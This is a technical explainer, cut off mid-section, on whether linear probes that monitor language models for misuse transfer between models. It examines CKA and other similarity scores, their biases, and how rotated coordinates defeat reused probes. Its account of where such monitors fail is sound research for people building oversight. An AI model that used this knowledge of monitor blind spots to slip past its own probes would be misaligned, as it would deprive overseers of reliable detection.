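# Can two models share the same representational geometry while linear probes fail to transfer between them?

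## Activations, probes and the argument for reusing them

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among the vectors that a neural network computes for a set of inputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores one of those vectors for some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Two language models can have nearly the same representational geometry, by the standard similarity scores, while a linear probe trained on one does badly on the other. This matters in practice because some companies use probes to monitor deployed models, flagging inputs or behavior of concern with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put misuse-detecting probes into the public versions of its Gemini model. When a company replaces a monitored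 model, it has to decide what to do with the monitor.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the state of the computation is a vector of d numbers, called the activation and written h.

Most probes take h from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now-standard account of this stream. The stream at a token position starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. So at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier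 layers have added, and a layer's contribution stays unless a later layer cancels it. The width d varies by model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared six open models with widths between 2,560 and 4,096.

Researchers still have to choose which layer and token to probe. Alpman and Altun mainly use the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through the layers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and on a true one that differed only in the city (Toronto), copied individual activations from the true run into the false one, and measured how far the model's output moved toward "TRUE". Some of the activations with a large effect were at the end of the statement, over its last word and closing punctuation, so they placed their probes there.

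### Features as directions

In older word-embedding models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector changed the gender of a word. Gender in these models is an example of a linear feature, a property of the input or of the model's own state that one can read from the activation along a single direction. If truth is a linear feature at some layer, the activations for true statements tend to lie further along one direction than those for false statements.

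The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and some represent the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and refusal.

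Whether a property appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black or white" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" on the same network reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. If so, finding a truth direction in one model does not guarantee finding one in its successor, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse a probe.

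Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors rely on the same picture. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so each dictionary entry is a candidate feature. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations while the model runs to change its output, for example to switch its replies from English to another language. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers, and that they change in different ways when the coordinates of the activation space change.

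### Training a linear probe

A linear probe computes the score

w·h + b

where w is a weight vector with one entry for each entry of h, the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant offset. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Fitting w and b takes labeled texts: one runs each text through the model, saves h at the chosen layer and position, and looks for values that give positive examples high scores and negative examples low ones. If the property belongs to a whole prompt and not to one token, the probe can average its scores over the tokens. Running the finished probe costs very little, because the model has already computed h.

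Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a probe. It converts the score s into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then adjusts w and b in small steps to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident wrong answers. Practitioners often regularize the probe by adding a penalty on large weights. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It takes activations at the final token, subtracts their mean, fits w without an offset over 1,000 steps, and tests on the 30 percent of each dataset kept out of training.

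The mean-shift probe requires no fitting or tuning. Its weight vector is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, w = μ₊ − μ₋. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

The mean-shift probe and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Take a toy model with two coordinates, in which truth moves an activation one unit to the right and falsehood moves it one unit to the left. Suppose an unrelated property, such as whether the statement is about a city, adds or subtracts (2, 2). The true statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean-shift probe has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. It recovers the truth direction exactly but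 misclassifies two of the four statements, because the true statements score 6 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −6. Logistic regression settles on the direction (1, −1), along which activations within a class do not vary, so both true statements score 1 and both false ones −1. This separates the classes perfectly, but the weight vector is 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth moves the activation.

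Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the feature direction it is supposed to find. In their experiments, mean-shift probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression probes, but intervening along the mean-shift directions had more effect on the model's output.

### AUROC and above-chance retention

Most transfer experiments report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The mean-shift probe correctly orders three of the toy model's four true–false pairs (6 > 2, 6 > −6 and −2 > −6, but −2 < 2), so its AUROC is 0.75. The logistic probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe has the order backwards, so flipping the sign of w would fix it.

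AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so the offset b and the threshold don't affect it. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still flag every input if someone sets the threshold badly.

For a transferred probe the natural comparison is a probe trained on the target model itself, often called the native probe. Dividing one AUROC by the other flatters the transferred probe, since even a coin flip scores 0.5. Above-chance retention subtracts the 0.5 first:

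(transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, Alpman and Altun found an AUROC of 0.970 for transferred mean-shift probes and 0.976 for native ones. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each gives a retention of 0.470/0.476, or about 99 percent. Without the subtraction, a transferred probe that performed at chance would still show 51 percent retention instead of 0.

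Retention figures also depend on which native probe is the baseline, and they mean little unless that probe is specified. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same kind of transferred probe keeps 86 percent of the above-chance performance of a native mean-shift probe but only 74 percent of that of a native logistic probe, which is stronger.

### Direct transfer, mapped transfer and retraining

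The source is the model the probe was trained on, and the target is the model we want to use it on. There are three ways to get a working probe on the target, and a lot of disagreement about whether "probes transfer" comes from confusing them.

Direct transfer applies the source probe's w and b unchanged to the target's activations. If the two models have different widths, the dot product is undefined. Even with equal widths, direct transfer may fail because the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Entry 17 of h in one model therefore has no particular reason to correspond to entry 17 in another. Direct transfer is mostly worth trying between versions of a single model, such as before and after further training.

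Mapped transfer translates the target model's activations into the source model's space before applying the probe. Running a set of unlabeled anchor texts through both models gives paired activations, which are used to fit a map g from the target's space to the source's. The probe then scores each new input with w·g(h) + b. If g is linear, it can be multiplied into w in advance, and the probe takes no more compute to run than before. Alpman and Altun fitted rotations on 600 sentences from a question-answering dataset. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) between smaller and larger models of the same family.

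Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angular distances to a few hundred anchor texts. They train a probe on these distances in the source model, then apply it frozen to the distances in the target model. This belongs with mapped transfer because the probe's input is a list of distances rather than a raw activation, although they call it applying the probe directly.

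Retraining means fitting a new probe to labeled activations from the target model. Alpman and Altun consider this usually preferable when the original labeled texts are still available, since it takes few resources. The alternatives are appealing mostly because they avoid relabeling after an upgrade. Retraining supports a weaker conclusion than the other two methods, because a good retrained probe shows that the property is decodable in the target but not whether the old decision rule still works.

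Chen and colleagues moved a sparse autoencoder from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one and built probes on its features. A probe refitted on the larger model was nearly as accurate as one built on that model's own autoencoder, while a probe reused without refitting was clearly better than chance on most datasets. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two results, but a reader who remembers only that "transferred probes" did well will likely take the refitted probe's accuracy as evidence that probes can be reused unchanged.

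### Why people expect probes to transfer

Much of the optimism goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common geometry that reflects the statistics of the world behind the training data. Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with each other about which images were similar. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when tested on captions and their matching pictures.

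They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, which further limits the possible representations. They acknowledged that their score, the average share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common, rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1 between language and vision models.

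Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper models get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbors remained. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, while trained ones scored 0.612. Shared architecture must therefore account for part of the resemblance.

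### The argument in five steps

The argument from "these models have similar geometry" to "this monitor will work on the new model" has five steps, though people rarely write them all down. Each step depends on the one before, so if any step fails, the similarity score is no longer a reason to expect transfer. A particular probe might still transfer for some other reason.

1. A high similarity score shows that two models arrange inputs alike. The score is a single number, computed on one collection of texts, and the step treats it as evidence about the arrangement in general.

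2. So a simple map links their coordinates. "Simple" usually means a rotation or an affine map. Huh and colleagues draw this inference themselves: between aligned representations, the transition "should be a simple function that's easily obtained".

3. That map carries each feature's direction to the direction holding the same feature in the target. Chen and colleagues build on a version of this, reasoning that linear features should transfer if two models represent enough of them as directions in similarly organized spaces. They doubt the strongest form, in which every feature is a direction and every good model shares it. The demanding word is "each". One fits the map to whole activations, over all the anchor texts at once, and the feature that a monitor needs may account for a very small part of how those activations differ.

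4. So the carried probe detects the same property there. This assumes that the probe's weights survive the trip along with the feature, and in the toy model the logistic weights and the truth direction were 45 degrees apart to begin with. It also assumes that the label means the same thing in both models. For "this prompt asks for malware" it does. For "this model is about to change its answer to agree with the user", the correct label for a given prompt depends on which model is answering.

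5. So a monitor validated on the old model can be trusted on the new one. This is the hope that Bakker and Louizos express when they describe reusing a validated monitor without any labels from the target model. The claim is now about decisions and no longer about ranking. It takes in the threshold, the rate of false alarms on real traffic, and the behavior of the probe on inputs that nobody included in the validation set, some of them written by people trying to get past it.

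## What similarity scores such as CKA measure

Step 1 of the argument rests on a single similarity score. To compute any of the scores below, we run the same n inputs through two models and stack their activations into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per dimension. We then subtract each column's mean, so adding the same vector to all of one model's activations doesn't change the score.

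### Linear CKA

Multiplying X by its own transpose gives XXᵀ, a table with n rows and n columns that holds the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs. YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. Linear CKA, the usual form of centered kernel alignment, compares the two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors of n² numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, and 0 when no direction in one model correlates with any direction in the other.

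The toy model from the previous section can serve as X. Its four statements are A (true, about a city) at (3, 2), B (true, not about a city) at (−1, −2), C (false, about a city) at (1, 2) and D (false, not about a city) at (−3, −2). Suppose a second model has three dimensions and encodes truth as ±1 on the first and topic as ±1 on each of the other two. It places A, B, C and D at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Both sets already have mean zero. The dot products below show the toy model's value before the slash and the second model's after it.

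| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 / 3 | −7 / −1 | 7 / 1 | −13 / −3 |
| B | −7 / −1 | 5 / 3 | −5 / −3 | 7 / 1 |
| C | 7 / 1 | −5 / −3 | 5 / 3 | −7 / −1 |
| D | −13 / −3 | 7 / 1 | −7 / −1 | 13 / 3 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each cell and adding up each row gives 92, 44, 44 and 92, for a total of 272. The squared entries add up to 1,168 for the toy model and 80 for the second model, so the norms are 34.2 and 8.9. CKA is 272 / (34.2 × 8.9), or about 0.89.

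The score is high even though the two arrangements have different shapes. In the toy model, A and D are 7.2 apart and B and C are 4.5 apart, while in the second model both pairs are 3.5 apart. The toy model's points form a slanted parallelogram and the second model's form a rectangle, so no combination of rotation and rescaling can make them match.

The example also shows why CKA can compare models of different widths. One model had two dimensions and the other three, but both tables were four by four because a table's size depends only on the number of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) popularized CKA for comparing neural networks partly for this reason. More recently, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 276 pairings of 23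 language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

CKA returns a single number, not a map between two models' activations. If Q is any rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotating a model's activations leaves its table of inner products unchanged. A model and its rotated copy score 1 whatever Q is, so the score can't be used to recover Q, which is needed to move a probe from one to the other.

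Some variants fill the tables with values other than dot products. RBF CKA uses exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between two inputs' activations. With a small σ, only near neighbors contribute much. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone since has used the linear form.

### Four other scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes a distance between every pair of inputs within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances, often by rank. With Euclidean distances and rank correlation, the two toy arrangements score 0.74. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that RSA can be sensitive to rotations. This is true with correlation distance, which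 subtracts the average of each activation vector's entries from that vector, because a rotation can change that average. A rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, and Raju (2026) notes in *Geometric Stability* that the same holds for cosine distances.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Stretching or skewing one model's activations doesn't change the score, because the weights can undo any invertible linear map. The parallelogram and the rectangle therefore score 1.

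But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this tolerance gives the same result for all representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided the activations are linearly independent. A linear map can then turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. For a model of width 4,096, CCA is therefore informative only with well over 4,096 inputs. Two variants try to reduce the problem by giving less influence to minor directions. SVCCA discards the smallest principal components (the directions of variation, ranked by how much the activations vary along them), and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the activations it accounts for.

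Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time. PWCCA did so 11.1 percent of the time, and CCA 1.4 or 10.6 percent, depending on how they averaged the correlations. This result greatly improved CKA's reputation, but all the scores did reasonably well on the same test with transformers.

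Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation. The minimum of ‖Y − XR‖² over all rotations R (reflections allowed) is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

where the last norm is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the strengths of the links between directions in X and directions in Y. Researchers usually divide each matrix by its norm first, which puts the result between 0 and 2, with 0 for a perfect fit. If the widths differ, one can pad the narrower matrix with zeros. The toy pair comes out at 0.17. Unlike CKA, this calculation involves an actual rotation, although a paper that reports only the distance has thrown it away. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA is an average agreement between linear decoders trained on the two models, and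 that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar decoders on average while the reverse does not always hold.

Mutual nearest neighbors is the score used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each input, it compares the lists of the k closest other inputs in each model and computes the share of neighbors the two lists have in common, then averages this share over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. The score depends heavily on k. For the toy pair, it is 1 at k = 1, because each statement has the same nearest neighbor in both models, but 0.75 at k = 2. At k = 3 it is 1 again, because every list contains all the other statements. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score must approach 1 for any two models as k approaches the number of inputs.

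Neighbor lists also leave out distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues' idealized argument predicts that models will come to agree on pairwise distances, but their score checks only which items are neighbors. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), versions of the score that also require distances to match show less convergence among larger models, and the trend weakens further as the requirement gets stricter.

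The table gives the changes to one model's activations that leave each score the same, along with the results for the toy pair.

| Score | Shift | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Toy pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes | 0.89 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and rank correlation | same | same | same | changes | 0.74 |
| Average CCA correlation | same | same | same | same | 1.00 |
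| Procrustes distance, normalized (0 is best) | same | same | same | changes | 0.17 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, Euclidean | same | same | same | changes | 1.00 at k = 1, 0.75 at k = 2 |

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should stay the same when activations are rotated but change when they are stretched along some directions. Stretching the activations changes how gradient descent proceeds, and networks trained from different starting points tend to have similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions seems to carry information. This makes such a score reasonable for studying how networks learn, but less clearly suitable for predicting probe transfer, since an affine map can undo a stretch that lowers CKA.

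### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation, from earlier statistical work, for matrices of independent random numbers. When both have width d, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

At width 4,096, two matrices of independent random noise have a CKA of about 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. The score is high with few inputs because every input has a large positive dot product with itself, which puts large values on the diagonals of both tables of dot products even if the models have nothing else in common. When there are many dimensions and few inputs, the diagonal outweighs the other entries, and both tables look like multiples of the identity matrix.

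The formula assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but real activations vary mostly in a few, so the bias is often smaller. Potter and colleagues got an average score of 0.106 between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,000 passages, far below the score expected from noise of that width. Measuring the bias for a particular pair of models requires a control.

A standard control is to shuffle the rows of Y, which pairs each input's activation in one model with a different input's activation in the other. Murphy and colleagues did this in 2024 with image classifiers and brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, so most of the score did not come from the two systems responding alike to the same image.

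They recommend a debiased version, which Kornblith and colleagues had already described in 2019. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and replaces every other entry aᵢⱼ with

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − cⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ and cⱼ are the sums of the entry's row and column, and t is the sum of the whole table. One then takes the cosine between the two corrected tables as before. The result is close to 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. In the brain experiment it was zero for shuffled scans and small but positive for the correctly paired fMRI scans. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used a related estimator, again with zeroed diagonals, that works on small batches and so avoids holding all the activations in memory. Both fixes are old and cheap, but plenty of papers still report the ordinary version, often without saying which one they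 used.

Gröger and colleagues extended the shuffling idea to any score. They recompute the score on many shuffled copies of the data and find the value τ that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the observed score s is below τ. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This inflates scores further, because for two models with 32 layers each, the best match is the largest of 1,024 scores and will be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also searching for the best match in each shuffled copy.

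They then repeated the comparison between language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, so switching to Procrustes doesn't avoid the problem. For mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85, because that score's chance level is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, regardless of width. The remaining agreement did not extend to distances between neighbors, since RBF CKA with a small σ showed no alignment after calibration.

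### A few directions dominate

Debiased CKA still gives little weight to low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components. Each pair of components, one from each model, adds its squared overlap multiplied by both variances to the numerator. Suppose the two models share a direction along which activations spread a tenth as far as along the main one. Its variance is a hundredth as large in each model, so it contributes one ten-thousandth as much as the main direction to the numerator of CKA. In the Procrustes formula, it contributes one hundredth as much.

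In the networks that Kornblith and colleagues studied, two copies shared mainly the largest components. Near the output there were about ten of these, the same as the number of image classes the networks had learned to tell apart. Raju found that deleting only the largest component from a set of activations reduced its CKA with the original to 0.27, so a single component can account for much of the score.

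Deleting small components has the opposite result. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt measured its effect on linear probes in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to separate positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable by a score once the distance it gave between the original and altered activations exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

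CKA reached this threshold only after 97 percent of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 percent to 63, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance reached its threshold after about 85 percent had been removed, with the probe at 70 percent accuracy, and PWCCA after about 55 percent, with the probe at 75. This is the most worrying result on CKA for someone hoping to reuse a probe, because the score stayed within the normal range for two "equivalent" models while the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing.

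But PWCCA is also sensitive to random seed. It rated the seventh layer of one BERT model as further from the seventh layer of a model trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed can affect the score more than a large change in depth. Ding and colleagues also checked how well each score ranked representations by their difference in probe accuracy. CKA was slightly the best when the representations came from different layers and clearly the worst when they differed in deleted components. Procrustes was close to the best in both cases, so they recommended it. No score predicted well how models trained from different seeds would differ on harder tests, such as sentences with numerical reasoning. Gröger and colleagues later found width bias, so anyone who follows the recommendation to use Procrustes now needs to add a shuffled control.

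### Outliers and harmless changes

CKA can also be low when a linear probe transfers directly between two sets of activations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 training images and made a copy. In the copy, they moved the activations for one class further and further away, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the copy fell to nearly zero, yet a linear classifier with the same weights labeled more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both.

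Moving a single image far enough had a similar effect. Davari and colleagues proved that as a group of inputs moves away from the rest, linear CKA approaches a limit that depends largely on the share of inputs moved. When only one input out of tens of thousands moves, the limit is close to zero.

Outliers can also raise the score. If the same input lies far from all the others in both models, the entries involving it dominate both tables, and CKA approaches 1 however the remaining inputs are arranged. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced the high similarity among the late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. A simple check is to drop the inputs with the largest activations and see whether the score stays high.

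Davari and colleagues also showed that a network can be trained to have nearly any pattern of CKA scores between its layers. One network's accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent when they increased the similarity among all its layers, and they gave others score maps shaped like a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. This took deliberate effort, and they say that such cases will never arise in many applications. Another example in the paper is harder to dismiss because it involved no such manipulation. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of a network trained on random labels, although their features were visibly different and not equally useful to linear probes.

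### Which inputs, and which layers

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the two models being compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations come from a model applied to data, so the models alone can't fully explain how alike the activations are. Potter and colleagues computed CKA on four collections of text and found relatively low agreement between the scores from WikiText (encyclopedia articles) and those from GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A pair of models that ranks as very similar on one may rank lower on the other. A monitor for cyberattack requests will run on neither kind of text, so these scores may not reflect how similar two models are on the monitor's inputs.

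The number of inputs also matters, even apart from the bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models on samples of different sizes. Linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a small σ needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the sample. Potter and colleagues used between 817 and 1,319 texts per collection, which is typical for work on language models. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with debiased CKA.

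Neighbor overlap held up well under calibration, but it also depends on sample size. Huh and colleagues measured it on 1,024 captioned images. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeats the measurement with up to a million and finds that the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models weakens as the collection grows. Among 1,024 varied images, an image's ten nearest neighbors may share little more than a broad subject, so agreement on them is fairly coarse. With a million images, the neighbors are much closer, and models have to agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ones.

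A CKA score for two models also depends on which layers are compared. Potter and colleagues summarized each pair of models in two ways, by averaging CKA over all pairs of layers and by averaging only each layer's best match. The two Gemma 3 models scored 0.106 by the first method and 0.288 by the second. Microsoft's phi-4 compared with itself scored 0.92 and 1, so an "overall CKA" of 0.92 can mean that two models are identical. For a monitor, the relevant score compares the layer that the probe reads with the layer that will replace it, and papers rarely report that score as their headline number.

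### A score of 0.9

Suppose someone reports a CKA of 0.9 between an old model and its replacement, measured at the probe's layer on 1,000 prompts. If shuffling how the prompts are paired between the models still gives scores up to 0.80, as it would for random noise of width 4,096, Gröger and colleagues' formula reduces the 0.9 to 0.5. If the shuffled scores reach only 0.1, the formula reduces it only to 0.89. Without the shuffled scores, the reader can't tell whether 0.9 reflects strong agreement or a much weaker relationship.

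If the score survives and doesn't depend on a few outliers, step 1 holds in a limited form. On prompts like those 1,000, the two models arrange the inputs in much the same way along the directions where their activations vary most. This is evidence of similarity and makes a good map between the models more likely. But it gives no particular reason to think that the models agree along a direction with little variance, and Ding and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy a probe can lose there before CKA registers a difference.

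The score alone also doesn't establish step 2. A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee that some rotation and rescaling maps one set of activations onto the other. The toy parallelogram and rectangle have a CKA of 0.89, and no rotation and rescaling maps one onto the other, although another linear map does so exactly. For two real models with a CKA of 0.9, we have to fit a map to find out whether a simple one links them, and what kind.

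## The same geometry in different coordinates

A linear probe trained on one model may do no better than guessing when applied unchanged to another, even if the two models have a CKA of exactly 1. A two-dimensional example is enough to show this.

### A square turned by 90 degrees

Suppose each input has two unrelated properties, f and n, each equal to +1 or −1, and we want to detect f. Model A places an input at (f, n), while model B places the same input at (−n, f). The probe w = (1, 0), with no offset, gives these scores:

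| f | n | Model A | Model B | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

In both models the four inputs form a square with sides of length 2, and the distance between any two inputs is the same in model A as in model B. The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. On model A the probe's score is f, and its AUROC is 1.0. On model B the score is −n. Of the four pairs of a positive and a negative example, the probe ranks one correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is 0.5. Model B still represents f, since the probe (0, 1) detects it perfectly, and retraining on B's activations would find that probe.

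The figure of 0.5 depends on f and n being unrelated in the test data. The borrowed probe's AUROC on model B is 0.20 if n equals f for 80 percent of the inputs, and 0.80 if n is the opposite of f for 80 percent of them. So a borrowed probe that scores fairly well on one dataset may be detecting something else that happens to correlate with the label there.

If model B had rotated the square by less than 45 degrees, the probe's AUROC would still be 1.0. But a random rotation of a high-dimensional space is almost never that small. It sends a given unit vector to a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The cosine between the original vector and the rotated one is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees.

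Suppose the two classes lie 4 standard deviations apart along the feature's direction, and activations vary equally in all directions. The probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own model. After a typical random rotation, it captures only 1/64 of that gap, so its AUROC falls to about 0.52, or 0.48 if the cosine is negative.

### Why training need not align the coordinates

Training optimizes a model's predictions, and a rotated copy of the model predicts equally well, so separate models can easily end up in different coordinates. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that even two languages inside a single model can have similar geometry without sharing coordinates.

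Geometric similarity is different from coordinate alignment. Two sets of representations are geometrically similar when they have similar distances and neighbors, which is what similarity scores measure. They are aligned when they hold the shared information along the same directions of a common space, so a probe fitted to one works on the other without refitting.

To find out when each property appears, Doshi and colleagues built pairs of artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, and every symbol expands into two at each of four levels, giving 16 tokens. The two languages share expansion rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for wording, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. They trained small transformers on text from both languages, varying the amount of text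 and the rate of code-switching, which is how often a phrase in one language is replaced by its counterpart in the other.

They tested alignment by cross-probing, which meant training a linear probe on activations from the first language to predict a hidden symbol that both languages share, then applying it unchanged to activations from the second. Without code-switching, more training data made the two languages geometrically more similar, but cross-probing accuracy stayed low however much data they added. With code-switching, the probe began to work on the second language once the amount of data passed a threshold roughly inversely proportional to the code-switching rate. This makes sense because only the mixed sentences contain pieces of both languages.

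The theory also includes an idealized network that keeps the languages in separate blocks of coordinates. If m is the vector for a piece of meaning, the network stores (m, 0) when the sentence is in the first language and (0, m) when it is in the second. Distances between sentences are the same in both languages, yet a probe (w, 0) gives every sentence in the second language a score of 0. Doshi and colleagues found that adding alignment to such a network barely changes the similarity of neighborhoods, so one can't tell from a high neighborhood score whether a probe will transfer directly.

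The cross-probing results compare languages inside one model. Doshi and colleagues also trained separate transformers on the two languages and found geometric similarity between them, but did not test whether probes transfer between them. Extending the result to separate models is therefore an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because two languages in one model don't line up without mixed text even though they share every weight. Models trained from different random starting points share no weights, and nothing in their training corresponds to the mixed text. A fine-tuned model is a different case because it starts with the original model's coordinates.

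### Separate models before and after a rotation

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models each trained on only one language. For 36 language pairs, they ran about 5,000 translated sentences through both models, fitted a rotation on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. At the final layer, the closest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 0.2 percent of the time without the rotation and 88.7 percent of the time with it. CKA was 0.713 in both cases because rotation doesn't change it.

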